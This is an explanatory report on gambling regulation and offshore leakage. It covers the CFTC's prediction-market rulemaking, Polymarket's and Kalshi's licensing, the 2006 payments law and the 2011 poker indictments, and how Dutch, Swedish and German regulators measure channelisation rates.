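The CFTC had already become much friendlier to the industry. In February 2026, under its new chairman, Michael Selig, it withdrew the 2024 proposal to ban election and sports contracts. In June it proposed a replacement, which the law firm K&L Gates describes in its *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026). The proposal defines gaming as an activity with rules, played for recreation or entertainment, whose outcome depends on the players' luck, skill or athletic ability. A contract on how many touchdowns a player scores therefore involves gaming, but one on attendance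 at the same game does not. Elections are not gaming either, as Kalshi had argued in almost a year of litigation.

The proposal would not automatically forbid gaming contracts. The CFTC would weigh a contract's usefulness for hedging or information against risks such as manipulation. An exchange could start trading a contract before the agency finished its review, and could refuse a request to suspend trading. A licensed exchange could now match an offshore product within days, whereas Kalshi's election contracts had taken almost 16 months.

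The 267-page proposal did not mention offshore venues, according to Chepkova. Chepkova worries that its limits on sports markets, ages and product design will send Americans to sites with no such limits. The CFTC may have thought that a rule about which contracts an exchange can list was the wrong place to deal with unlicensed exchanges, but it had announced no separate plan for them. Reed Shaw makes nearly the opposite complaint in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (2026), arguing that industry-friendly officials at the agency are misapplying the law to limit their own power over licensed exchanges.

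The CFTC approved the final rule, "Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations", on 4 December 2026 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). A day earlier, it had proposed strict rules on advertising to retail customers (Gayed, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, 2026). The final rule takes effect 60 days after publication, so it cannot explain any of the trading figures above.

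### Polymarket's return

Polymarket got its licence in July 2025 by buying QCEX, a small derivatives exchange that the CFTC had already licensed. In early September the CFTC said it would not take enforcement action against the exchange, and Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called this a "green light to go live". The US app launched on 2 December 2025, at first with only sports contracts, according to Front Office Sports' *Why Polymarket Has Avoided Legal Pushback So Far*. It was invitation-only until May 2026.

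Polymarket now runs two exchanges under one name. Customers of the US exchange pay in dollars, choose from fewer contracts and trade under CFTC rules. Customers of the international exchange pay in cryptocurrency, and the site blocks US internet addresses. Todd Phillips of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, called the international exchange the place "where anything goes". Executives told the Associated Press that the two exchanges are kept separate.

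The US exchange grew slowly at first. In April 2026 it handled about $1.6 billion in trades, less than a fifth of the international exchange's volume. Its monthly volume rose from $4.04 billion in June to $14.77 billion in October, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026). The June and October figures use face value, so they may not be comparable with the April one. The football World Cup and the start of the American football season also account for some of the rise. On one Sunday in November, contracts that bundle several outcomes, like a bookmaker's accumulator, made up more than 70% of the volume. As with Kalshi, it looks more like sports bettors arriving than Polymarket's old customers returning.

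Polymarket's US exchange still had compliance problems after it was licensed. In February 2026 a payment processor was rejecting more than 80% of deposits to it as fraudulent, and the head of compliance resigned after documenting the problem. Tupikova (2026, *WSJ*) takes this account from the Wall Street Journal. By July, Polymarket had hired a new compliance chief from Robinhood, along with former FBI and Justice Department officials.

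The legal status of Americans on the international exchange depends on who is enforcing the law. ABC News' *FBI raids Polymarket founder’s home in criminal probe of election betting platform* reports that the 2024 criminal investigation was partly about whether Polymarket had broken its settlement by letting them in. At the time, officials did not consider blocking US internet addresses enough to rule out a violation. After they dropped the case, a derivatives lawyer told O'Boyle (2026), in *A Tale Of Two Polymarkets*, that blocking addresses had become sufficient and that the change was a policy choice, as the statute had stayed the same.

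In July 2026, PYMNTS's *CFTC Investigation of Polymarket Broadens Compliance Questions for Prediction Markets* (2026) covered reports of a new investigation by the agency. According to EconoTimes, CNBC later reported that the subjects include Polymarket's advertising and whether the company has complied with the 2022 settlement on US access. CNBC disclosed that it has a commercial relationship with Kalshi and a minority investment in it. If the investigation finds that Polymarket let Americans in, the company has more to lose than in 2022, because it now holds a licence that the CFTC could threaten.

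### Did exile pay?

In a 2017 article, the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry used the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for building a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Uber and Airbnb are examples. Such a company often starts in a legal grey area and grows quickly, so that by the time officials act, its users and investors make a ban politically difficult. Stephen Piepgrass, a lawyer at Troutman Pepper Locke, told Front Office Sports that prediction markets were betting on this strategy, pushing so hard that people would come to see them as inevitable.

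In purely financial terms, Polymarket did well out of its years offshore. The CFTC fined it $1.4 million. In October 2025, two months before its US app launched, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to invest up to $2 billion in the company. Polymarket was already famous when it returned to the US, largely because it had published odds on an American election while it could not lawfully sell the contracts to Americans. By November 2026 it reported annualized revenue of more than $1.8 billion.

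Kalshi, which got its licence first, has done at least as well as Polymarket. Investors valued it at $40 billion in November 2026, and its April volume was well ahead of Polymarket's. Kalshi also paid for the lawsuit that opened US exchanges to election contracts, and Polymarket gained the right to list them when it bought QCEX. Kalshi is arguably the better example of regulatory entrepreneurship, since it used its licence to change the law while Polymarket waited abroad.

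Polymarket was also lucky. The administration that raided Coplan's home in November 2024 was about to leave office, and its successor dropped the case. Donald Trump Jr., the new president's son, advises Kalshi and has invested in Polymarket through his venture capital firm. A company planning its strategy in January 2022 could not have counted on any of this. Intrade, which had also served Americans from abroad, closed a few months after the CFTC sued it, so anyone who judges the offshore strategy by Polymarket alone will overestimate its chance of success.

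### A federal licence against state gambling law

Kalshi's federal licence has itself become a means of regulatory arbitrage. A bettor who spends $50 on 100 Kalshi contracts at 50 cents each receives $100 if the chosen team wins, the same as from a $50 bet at even odds with a bookmaker. The bookmaker generally needs a licence from each state where it takes bets and pays tax there. Most states with legal sports betting also require customers to be 21. Kalshi relies on one federal licence to offer the contract nationwide, and it admits customers from the age of 18. In Riles's terms this is categorical arbitrage. For Ohio, Kalshi resembles an offshore bookmaker, even though it is based in New York, because it takes bets from Ohio residents without a state licence.

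Kalshi and the CFTC reject this description. They argue that sports contracts are swaps, which Congress placed under a single national regulator, so state gambling law does not apply to them on a licensed exchange. The businesses do work differently, since an exchange matches traders with one another while a bookmaker usually sets the odds and takes the other side. But state-licensed bookmakers seem to regard the products as close substitutes. DraftKings and FanDuel have both entered prediction markets, much as large British bookmakers opened offshore businesses after Victor Chandler did.

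The courts disagree. K&L Gates lists these rulings from 2026, all of them preliminary:

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Federal court, Ohio | Refused to protect Kalshi from state law |
| 6 April | Third Circuit (New Jersey) | Protected Kalshi |
| 5 May | Federal court, Arizona | Protected licensed exchanges |
| 17 June | Federal court, Michigan | Refused to protect Polymarket US |
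| 7 July | Federal court, New York | Refused to protect Kalshi |
| 20 July | State court, Washington | Issued an injunction against Kalshi |
| 27 July | Federal court, Minnesota | Blocked a state ban on prediction markets |
| 28 July | Federal court, Wisconsin | Refused the CFTC's request to stop state enforcement |

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought Kalshi had a reasonable chance of showing that its sports contracts are swaps and that federal law displaces New Jersey's. The Michigan court read the definition more narrowly, holding that a swap must have an inherent connection with economic consequences and that Polymarket's sports products have no such connection. If that reading prevails, licensed exchanges could lose their sports business, which has driven most of their growth.

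Exchanges already face conflicting orders. In July a Michigan state court told Kalshi to cancel certain trades by Michigan residents, and the CFTC then used emergency powers to tell Kalshi to honour them. Kalshi reportedly told the court that it had cancelled the trades before the CFTC's directive arrived. In August Kalshi blocked users in Washington (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi blocks Washington users as court fight grows*). Polymarket's US app launched in all 50 states, but by mid-2026 it was available in a little over 40.

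On 5 November the CFTC told licensed exchanges to stop restricting access by state within 30 days, or explain why they could not. Exchanges must also make sure their brokers do not block access, according to Halvorsen (2026), in *CFTC impartial-access order lands in state-ban fight*. The agency relied on a regulation that requires exchanges to provide "impartial access" under criteria that do not discriminate. So the CFTC expects Polymarket to block Americans from its offshore exchange while telling it not to block residents of particular states, such as Ohio, from its licensed one. The order does not mention state courts, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Tells Prediction Exchanges to End State Geofencing*. A court injunction would be an obvious explanation for an exchange to give.

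State geoblocks could also increase leakage. Someone in Washington who loses access to Kalshi can still reach Polymarket's international exchange with a VPN, and a state has even less power over that exchange than the CFTC does. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people switch this way.

The 30 days ran out on 5 December. New Jersey had asked the Supreme Court in September to hear its case against Kalshi. Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia supported the request (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Kalshi has asked the justices to decline the case, arguing that lower courts should first consider the CFTC's new rules, and the petition was still pending in early December (Tupikova, 2026, *Kalshi Tells Supreme Court New Jersey Petition Is Premature*).

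## What happened when the US cut off payments to offshore gambling sites?

In October 2006 the US made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets. Offshore firms listed on the London Stock Exchange stopped serving Americans within weeks, but several privately owned rivals stayed and gained some of those customers. The largest of these rivals lost the US market after prosecutors charged their founders in April 2011. Smaller offshore sites still take American bets. PokerStars, one of the companies prosecutors targeted, later obtained a US licence.

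### A law aimed at payments

Americans were the offshore industry's main customers. Online gambling took in $13 billion worldwide in 2005, half of it from the US (Laffey, 2008, *Risky Business*). US casinos stayed out of the online market because the Justice Department believed that the Wire Act of 1961, which bans interstate sports betting by wire, covered all online gambling. From 2003 the department pressed card issuers to refuse gambling payments. Offshore sites responded by using e-wallets, accounts that customers could fund from a card or bank and then use to pay a casino.

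The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept a card payment, transfer or cheque for an unlawful bet. The people responsible can go to prison for up to five years. Other federal and state laws determine which bets are unlawful, so the Act applies if a bet is illegal either where the customer places it or where the business receives it. The Act does not apply to individual bettors (Congressional Research Service, 2006). In the user's inequality, Congress left the expected penalty *P* alone and tried to raise the friction *F*.

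Banks and card networks also had to help block the payments, as the Congressional Research Service's *Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (UIGEA) and Its Implementing Regulations* explains. Card networks could do this fairly easily, because they give each merchant a code for its type of business and can refuse payments that carry the gambling code. Cheques have no such code, so regulators exempted most banks that handle cheques and transfers, leaving the duty with those that deal directly with the gambling business or its foreign bank.

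Banks also had good reason to block lawful payments along with unlawful ones. The U.S. Code protects a bank from liability if it refuses a payment it reasonably believes is unlawful, and regulators said they could not force banks to serve lawful gambling sites.

The Act exempts commodities transactions, which helps explain why exchanges such as Kalshi do not face the same payments ban. It also exempts bets that a state authorises within its own borders, so states could still issue licences.

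### Listed firms left and private firms stayed

London-listed gambling companies lost more than £3 billion in market value in a day after the announcement. Shares in PartyGaming, which ran PartyPoker and earned about three-quarters of its revenue in the US, fell 58%, according to The Independent's *Internet gambling firms in freefall*. Laffey counted 14 listed firms that served or supported the US market, with a combined value of £9.5 billion in June 2006 and about £3 billion a year later.

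These firms had been willing to take some legal risk, and Sportingbet had warned investors in its prospectus that its activities probably broke US law. But a listed company has named directors, published accounts and shareholders who may not want to own a criminal business. US police had also arrested executives of two such companies at American airports that summer. Laffey argues that listing on the stock market had made the firms respectable but also forced them out. Private firms had less to lose. Absolute Poker announced that it would stay because Congress had "no control" over its payments.

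The market research firm Nielsen measured US visitors to ten gambling sites before and after the Act. The sites' combined traffic fell 56% between September and October 2006, according to MediaPost's *President Signs Bill; Internet Gambling Folds in Half*.

| Site | September 2006 | October 2006 | Change | Kept taking US bets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartyPoker | 7.48 million | 2.50 million | −67% | No |
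| Casino On Net (888) | 1.61 million | 0.45 million | −72% | No |
| PokerStars | 1.65 million | 1.35 million | −18% | Yes |
| Full Tilt Poker | 0.44 million | 0.62 million | +42% | Yes |
| Bodog | 0.65 million | 0.68 million | +4% | Yes |

PartyPoker lost almost 5 million visitors, while Full Tilt gained fewer than 200,000, so most of those visitors did not switch immediately. Many were probably casual visitors who never bet. Comscore (2006), another research firm, found a smaller drop of 27% across the whole category.

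Comscore (2007) found that the private poker sites grew between May and June 2007, and attributed the rise to the approaching World Series of Poker. This weakens Laffey's use of that growth as evidence that customers soon moved to those sites. PokerStars had 1.6 million US visitors in June, about as many as Nielsen had counted before the Act. Full Tilt had grown much more, to 1.1 million, and had 4.7 million by October 2010, according to MarketingProfs' *Top Gaining Site Categories Led by Gambling in October*.

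PartyGaming gave more direct evidence of switching. According to Card Player, it told investors in 2007 that some high-value players had left since October 2006 for sites that still accepted Americans. Some of these players were presumably not American, since serious poker players want many opponents and the Americans were playing elsewhere. If so, PartyGaming also lost customers it was free to serve because it excluded Americans.

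### How much gambling did the Act prevent?

Surveys of young people suggest that internet gambling fell sharply, but only temporarily. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Card Playing Down Among College-Age Youth; Internet Gambling Also Declines* (2007) reports that weekly internet gambling among 18- to 22-year-olds fell from 5.8% in 2006 to 1.5% in 2007. The Act cannot explain all of this fall, because poker was going out of fashion and weekly card playing for money, online or off, also fell, from 16.3% to 4.4% among men of that age.

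Monthly internet gambling among young men then rose from 4.4% in 2008 to 16.0% in 2010, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Internet Gambling Grows Among Male Youth Ages 18 to 22*. Weekly use stayed at about 3%, so most of the new users gambled only occasionally.

The sudden drop in October 2006 came mainly from companies leaving rather than from banks blocking payments. Banks did not have to comply with the blocking rules until June 2010, although some had stopped handling gambling payments earlier.

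*The Online Poker Database of the University of Hamburg (OPD-UHH)* (Fiedler, 2012) tracked 4.6 million player identities on five sites for six months. It estimated that by 2009–10 about 1.43 million Americans were playing poker online for money, and that the sites' annual income from them was $973 million. It also compared 15 countries and found that banning online poker had no significant effect on how many people played, presumably because governments weren't enforcing the bans.

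Fifteen countries is a very small sample, though, and his own figures for Canada suggest the US restrictions had some effect. Canada had 346,000 players in a population of about 34 million, or 1%, while the American rate was just under 0.5%. Canadians and Americans differ in other ways, but the payments law probably explains some of that gap.

### The 2011 indictments

Poker sites that kept serving US customers had to hide what those customers were paying for. Prosecutors alleged that PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker disguised deposits as purchases from hundreds of fake online shops, which supposedly sold items like jewellery and golf balls. When banks began closing the accounts, the companies' payment processors looked for small, struggling banks. One processor and an associate agreed to invest $10 million in SunFirst Bank in Utah. The bank's vice-chairman allegedly agreed to handle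 poker payments in return and asked for a $20,000 bonus.

On 15 April 2011, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged 11 people in a case against the three largest internet poker companies (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies*, 2011). It also seized five domain names, obtained an order freezing about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries, and sought at least $3 billion. Most of the defendants were abroad, but the companies needed their domain names and bank accounts every day, and all three closed their real-money games to Americans.

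Some players moved to other offshore sites. Full Tilt's cash-game traffic fell by nearly half, while traffic at Bodog, which still took Americans, rose almost 25%, according to GosuGamers' *Black Friday aftermath*. Full Tilt had averaged 14,600 players in May 2010, so it lost roughly 7,000. Bodog probably gained only a few hundred, since it was not among the ten networks in Fiedler's list, the smallest of which averaged 1,300. Casinos with poker rooms reported only a modest increase in traffic in the first days, according to Card Player's *Casinos Report Small Traffic Increase After Black Friday*. Many players still had money trapped online.

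Spending data suggest that the two crackdowns together had a large effect. Americans spent $2.6 billion on online gambling in 2012, according to Card Player's *Americans Spent $2.6 Billion On I-Gambling In 2012*, compared with about $6.5 billion in 2005. Over the same period, the world total rose from $13 billion to $33 billion. The 2012 figures came from the research firm H2 Gambling Capital and were published by the American Gaming Association (AGA), the casinos' trade group, while it was lobbying for federal legislation. The AGA would have preferred a larger number, which makes the low figure more believable. However, the 2005 and 2012 estimates may use different methods.

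### Full Tilt's missing money

Five days after the indictments, prosecutors let PokerStars and Full Tilt use their domain names again so they could refund American players (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *United States Enters Domain-Name Use Agreements with Two Online Poker Companies*, 2011). PokerStars paid quickly. Full Tilt could not, because it owed players around the world about $390 million and had about $60 million in the bank. In September 2011, prosecutors accused it of running a Ponzi scheme and paying its owners and directors more than $440 million while the shortfall grew.

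Payment blocking had contributed to the shortfall. As processors failed, Full Tilt could no longer collect some deposits from American bank accounts, but it credited the players anyway so that they would keep playing. It had never collected about $130 million of the money at its tables. Players could lose this money to others, who then expected to withdraw real dollars. Alderney, in the Channel Islands, had licensed Full Tilt and did not suspend the licence until June 2011. The offshore licence had therefore done little to reduce *L*, the customer's expected loss from fraud.

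PokerStars settled with the Justice Department in July 2012 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to forfeit $547 million to the US, acquire Full Tilt's assets and make $184 million available to Full Tilt's customers abroad. The US government handled repayments to Full Tilt's American customers, who began receiving money only in 2014, according to Casino Vendors' *Poker's Black Friday*. Absolute Poker's American customers waited longer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Pokerstars et al* records the hiring of a claims administrator for them in April 2017.

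### PokerStars' licence and the "bad actor" clauses

In December 2011 the Justice Department changed its view of the Wire Act, concluding that the law covered only sports betting. States could now license online poker with less legal risk, and they had to decide whether to admit companies that had stayed in the US market after 2006.

In 2013 Nevada passed a "bad actor" clause, which barred companies that had kept taking US bets after the cutoff from getting licences for five years. Supporters argued that firms that had obeyed the law at great expense should not have to compete with firms that had used those years to build a customer base. Opponents replied that the law on poker had been unclear and that such clauses mostly protected established casinos from their strongest competitor. Both arguments have some merit. California's lawmakers and gambling interests fought over similar clauses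 for years without passing an online poker law.

New Jersey had no such clause but reviewed each applicant's character. In 2013 PokerStars tried to buy a casino in Atlantic City, much as Polymarket later bought a licensed exchange. The AGA opposed the purchase, which fell through. That December the state's regulator suspended PokerStars' application, citing the unresolved charges against its founder, Isai Scheinberg, and other executives' involvement in its US business after 2006.

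A change of owner solved the problem. The Canadian company Amaya bought PokerStars' parent for $4.9 billion in 2014, and Scheinberg left the business. New Jersey approved PokerStars in September 2015, and the site opened there in March 2016. Scheinberg pleaded guilty in 2020 to running an illegal gambling business, and the judge sentenced him to time served and a $30,000 fine.

PartyGaming gained less from leaving the US. In 2009 it paid the US government $105 million over bets it had taken before the Act. Its successor, bwin.party, opened in New Jersey in November 2013, 28 months before PokerStars, but this head start in one state did not make up for the US business PartyGaming had given up. A rival bought bwin.party in 2016 for about £1.1 billion, less than a quarter of PartyGaming's value in June 2006.

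PokerStars' $731 million settlement equalled about nine months of poker revenue for the whole US market, on Fiedler's estimate. If PokerStars had 40% of that market, as it did of the world market in 2010, the settlement cost it a little under two years of its US revenue, and it had stayed in the US market for four and a half years. Staying paid off financially for PokerStars but ruined Full Tilt and Absolute Poker, and no company could have known in 2006 which outcome it would get.

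### Antigua's case against the US

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country that had licensed many of these betting businesses, challenged the US restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The US had promised in a trade agreement to open its market for "recreational services", except sport. Antigua argued that this included gambling, and in 2005 the WTO's appeal judges agreed, though the US said it had never intended to include gambling.

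The judges accepted that a country may restrict gambling to protect public morals. But they found that the US had not shown that it applied its restrictions equally, because a federal law on horse racing appeared to let American companies, but not foreign ones, take remote bets. Laffey notes that the US missed its April 2006 deadline to comply. It passed the payments law six months later.

The WTO cannot make a country pay damages, but it can let a country that wins a dispute withdraw trade benefits from the loser. Antigua asked to withdraw benefits worth $3.4 billion a year. In December 2007 arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, about 0.3% of what Americans had spent on online gambling in 2005. They assumed that the US could have complied by opening only horse-race betting to Antiguan firms.

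Antigua won its case but had very little power to make the US change its law. It is too small to hurt the US with tariffs, so the arbitrators let it suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property up to that value. Antigua received final permission in 2013 but did not use it. Meanwhile, the US moved to withdraw its original promise and offered concessions to other trading partners.

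### State letters to Bovada

Bovada, which took over Bodog's American customers in 2011, became one of the best-known offshore sites for sports betting and casino games. Michigan's gaming regulator sent it a cease-and-desist letter in May 2024, and Bovada soon closed its site to Michigan residents. Other states sent similar letters, and Bovada left several more, including Colorado, Connecticut, Ohio and West Virginia. It had already excluded New York, New Jersey, Nevada, Maryland and Delaware.

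A letter may work because an offshore site loses little by leaving one state and reduces the chance of something worse. The customers may not have moved to licensed sites, since many other offshore sites remained open to them. States also lack the federal government's reach over banks and domain names. In August 2025, 50 state and territorial attorneys general asked the Justice Department to act against offshore gambling. According to *US Offshore Gambling Growth Outpacing Legal Sites, Report Says*, such requests are long-standing, and no crackdown like the one in 2011 has followed.

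### How much illegal betting remains?

Offshore sites do not publish their accounts, so every estimate of their revenue depends heavily on its method. *Completely Made Up Numbers* points out that the licensed industry also uses these estimates to lobby for more legal betting. The AGA's estimates from August 2025 appear in The Spokesman-Review and TribLive. Yield Sec, which monitors gambling markets, produced a much higher figure for 2023, according to IMGL (2024). A later market-intelligence report, summarised in AlienWP's *US Online Gambling Market Reaches $90 Billion with Offshore Operators Dominating*, gives an even higher figure.

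| Estimate | Illegal revenue a year | Illegal share | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All illegal gambling | $53.9 billion | 31.9% of US gambling | AGA |
| Illegal casino sites | $18.6 billion | not given | AGA |
| Illegal sports betting, including local bookmakers | $5 billion | about 24% of sports betting | AGA |
| Illegal online gambling, 2023 | $41 billion | about 70% of online gambling | Unclear |
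| Unlicensed online gambling, probably 2024 | $67 billion | 74% of online gambling | Unclear |

The AGA's total is a poor measure of spending on offshore sites, because $30.3 billion of it comes from unregulated gaming machines in places such as bars and shops. The other two categories total $23.6 billion. If licensed sites took in about $23 billion, as the $90 billion estimate implies, the channelisation rate by spending was about 50% on the AGA's figures and 26% on the other report's.

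Licensing seems to have helped most where states allowed a close legal substitute. As legal sports betting spread, the AGA's estimate of the illegal share fell from 36% in 2022 to about 24% in 2025, according to Blask. Only a handful of states license online casinos, and illegal casino sites increased their revenue by nearly 38% from 2022. This pattern supports the case for licensing, though the AGA's members have an interest in making that case.

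Other evidence is less encouraging. By the AGA's own figures, the share of online casino players who used only legal sites fell from 52% to 24% over the same period, while the share who used both legal and illegal sites rose to 49%. The gambling research firm GCI argues that without enforcement, legalisation simply makes the whole market bigger. It found that people lost 1.38% of their income to gambling in states where online casinos and sports betting were both legal, compared with 0.44% where neither was. States with keener gamblers may have been quicker to legalise, so the comparison does not prove that licensing caused the higher losses.

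## Do gamblers stay with licensed sites when the rules tighten?

Most gamblers stay with licensed sites. The Netherlands limited deposits in October 2024 and then raised its gambling tax twice, yet more than 90% of its online gamblers still use licensed sites. But those sites take only a little over half of the money Dutch players lose online. The regulator has revised this last figure so often that it is hard to tell how much the new rules changed the share.

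### How regulators measure the licensed share

Regulators know what licensed sites earn because the sites report their revenue and pay tax on it, but must rely on other data for offshore sites.

Surveys may miscount offshore gambling because, according to Blask, players underreport their use of offshore sites and often can't tell whether a brand has a licence. Comparing web traffic to licensed and unlicensed sites avoids that problem, but doesn't show whether visitors bet or how much. Bank and card records would show actual payments, but would miss cryptocurrency deposits and payments that a processor has disguised, as happened with American poker before 2011.

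The Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, uses two other methods, described in its *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026). To count players, it buys data from a panel of about 6,000 people whose computers and phones record every site and app they open. A panel member counts as a player after opening a page that only account holders visit. To estimate the money involved, it looks at how often people search for offshore brands on Google.

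Only about 300 people on the panel gamble online, so small changes in the results mean little. The search data implied that the offshore market had quadrupled within a few months and then halved. The regulator traced the swings to just three operators, which it suspects of inflating their search numbers, and now excludes them from the data.

### Why counting players and counting money give different answers

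In an average month in the second half of 2025, about 480,000 people gambled only on licensed Dutch sites, 30,000 only on offshore sites and 20,000 on both. The channelisation rate, which is the licensed sites' share of the market, was 91% of players if people who used both count as offshore users, and 95% if they count as licensed users. Measured by players' net losses, it was 53%.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference between the two groups must be:

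- Licensed sites took €602 million in six months, or about €100 million a month. Divided among 500,000 users, that is €200 each.
- If €100 million was 53% of the total, offshore sites took about €89 million a month. Divided among 50,000 users, that is €1,780 each.

On these figures, the average offshore user loses nine times as much as the average licensed one, and about a tenth of players account for nearly half of all losses. Most offshore users may lose modest amounts while a few thousand lose very large amounts.

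The estimates could also be wrong. If the panel matches these proportions, only about 30 of its members use offshore sites, and some heavy offshore gamblers may refuse to install tracking software. If the true number of offshore users were twice as high, their average loss would fall to €890 a month, still more than four times the licensed average. The regulator also concludes that people on illegal sites probably lose considerably more.

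The Dutch panel also suggests that more people use only offshore sites than use both offshore and licensed sites, and that the offshore-only group is growing. In British research, by contrast, most users of unlicensed sites also gambled on licensed ones. The Dutch result is based on very few panel members, so it may not last.

### The Dutch deposit limits and tax rises

The Netherlands began licensing online casinos and betting sites in October 2021. Three years later it limited monthly net deposits to €300 for young adults and €700 for players aged 24 and over. Players can raise their limit only by showing that they can afford to deposit more. The tax on gambling revenue rose from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% in January 2026.

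The limits seem to have affected licensed sites much more than the tax did. The sites' revenue fell sharply when the limits began and then stayed fairly stable, according to *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), by the Dutch regulator Kansspelautoriteit and the Ministerie van Financiën. It dropped from €697 million to €600 million in a half-year, according to the regulator's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Najaar 2025* (2025). Licensed online gambling across the EU grew by 11% in 2025, so the Dutch stagnation was not part of a wider slump.

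The regulator and the finance ministry warn that they cannot isolate the effect of the tax, because operators may have adjusted before or after each rise and other rules changed around the same time. But some evidence points against a large effect. Licensed revenue was €321 million in the first quarter of 2026, just after the second rise, up from an average of €301 million a quarter in the previous half-year.

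The tax still raised less than the government expected. It was supposed to bring in an extra €108 million in 2025 and €216 million in 2026. Compared with 2024, receipts rose by only about €2 million in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is €57 million. Three licensed operators also announced in 2025 that they would leave the market, citing the tax as one reason, according to the Kansspelautoriteit.

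Some players got around the limits without going offshore. The limits apply to each account, so someone who reaches €700 on one licensed site can open an account on another. The average player used 3.2 licensed sites in the second half of 2025, up from 2.8 a year earlier. Active accounts rose to 1.38 million a month while the number of players fell. Using several sites weakens the protection, but it also lets people exceed the limits on sites that check the self-exclusion register and pay Dutch tax.

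It is much less clear what happened to the licensed share of money. The regulator has published several figures for roughly the same period:

| Published | Period | Licensed share of money |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | January to April 2025 | 51% |
| April 2026, annual report | Early 2025 | 49% |
| April 2026, monitoring report | First half of 2025 | 56% |
| April 2026, monitoring report | Second half of 2025 | 53% |
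| October 2026 | All of 2025 | 59% |

The 49% comes from SBC News (2026) and the 59% from Evans (2026), in *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue*. Evans also reports a licensed share of 54% in 2024, which would mean it rose in the first full year of the deposit limits. But in its April monitoring report, the regulator described a slow decline over several years that continued in 2025. In its letter to parliament about the October figures, reproduced in 1848.nl's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen najaar 2026 en Deelname aan kansspelen in Caribisch Nederland* (2026), the government describes the overall picture as unchanged.

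The Dutch regulator's data supports an estimate that offshore sites have between 40% and 50% of the money. It does not support the claim, common in press coverage, that strict rules caused a collapse in the use of licensed sites. The estimates for 2025 differ by ten percentage points depending on the method, which is more than any change the regulator has measured between periods with a single method. The licensed sites' share of both players and money had also begun to fall before the first tax rise.

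Industry forecasts have not been much more reliable. H2 Gambling Capital, a data firm, expected licensed revenue to fall by 3% in 2026 and the licensed share to drop to 47%, according to Chambers' *Gaming Law 2025* (2025). Licensed revenue instead rose by about 11% in the first half of 2026, to €670 million. The football World Cup probably explains part of the rise, but revenue was growing before it started.

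### Sweden's slow decline

Sweden began licensing private operators in January 2019, when offshore sites had roughly half of online gambling. The licensed share is now far higher, but it fell from 86% in 2023 to 85% in 2024 and 84% in 2025, according to AlienWP (2026). Sweden's regulator, Spelinspektionen, has a target of 90%.

According to Spelinspektionen's *Redovisning av uppdrag Fi2023/03130 den offentliga kontrollen över spelmarknaden* (2024), the government defined the channelisation rate as licensed companies' share of turnover in the part of the market that is open to competition. But the regulator calculates the rate by averaging the results of a survey of where people last gambled and an estimate based on web traffic, neither of which measures money. Sweden's 84% is therefore more comparable to the Dutch 91–95% than to the Dutch 53%, and it does not show that Sweden keeps far more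 of its gamblers' money on licensed sites than the Netherlands does.

The two Swedish methods also give different licensed shares for 2025, 89% from the survey and 78% from web traffic. The gap is widest for online casinos, where SBC News (2026) reports 81% from the survey and 68% from traffic. For sports betting, the survey figure is lower, at 89% compared with 95% from traffic. By both methods, casino players seem more likely than sports bettors to use unlicensed sites.

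The regulator leaves out one group of sites that accounted for 35% of visits to unlicensed sites, because the sites in this group often also offer services such as bartering and news. If all those visits counted as gambling, the traffic estimate would fall from 78% to about 70%, and the official rate from 84% to about 79%. The betting company ATG puts the true rate as low as 73%. ATG competes with unlicensed sites and benefits when politicians worry about them, but its figure is not far outside the range implied by the regulator's data.

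Sweden raised its tax on licensed gambling revenue from 18% to 22% in July 2024. The official estimate of the share of gambling that takes place on licensed sites fell by about one percentage point that year and another the year after, so there is no obvious break in the trend. Focus Gaming News' *Swedish gambling revenue rose slightly in 2025* reports that licensed online gambling and betting revenue grew by 3.3% in 2025. A licensed market can lose share while it grows if the offshore market grows faster.

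Swedish law also makes it harder to tell which gamblers have left the licensed system unlawfully. Spelinspektionen notes that not all unlicensed online gambling is illegal in Sweden, because the law covers only sites that target the Swedish market. A casino that operates in English and takes euros may fall outside the law, in which case its customers, like Victor Chandler's, would not count as leakage.

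### Taxes and limits in Germany, Ontario and Britain

The design of a tax can matter more than its headline rate, as in Germany. The German tax on online slots is 5.3% of stakes, whereas the Dutch tax is a share of what the operator keeps after paying winnings. Germany has licensed online slots nationwide since July 2021, with a maximum stake of €1 a spin and a monthly deposit limit of €1,000 across all licensed sites. A German player therefore cannot get round the deposit limit by opening more licensed accounts, as a Dutch player can.

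If a slot machine pays back €96 of every €100 staked, the operator keeps €4. The Dutch tax takes about €1.50 of that, but the German tax is about €5, so the operator loses money before paying any other costs and has to reduce the payout to stay in business. If it pays back €90 instead, a player who stakes €1,000 can expect to lose €100, compared with €40 on an untaxed offshore machine. Britain's betting tax had the same flaw until the 2001 reform.

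The German regulator has estimated that unlicensed sites have about a quarter of the online market. A 2023 study that industry associations commissioned from the economist Gunther Schnabl put their share at about half. The regulator has an interest in showing that its system works, and the industry wants lower taxes and looser limits. As in the Netherlands, the estimate depends heavily on the method.

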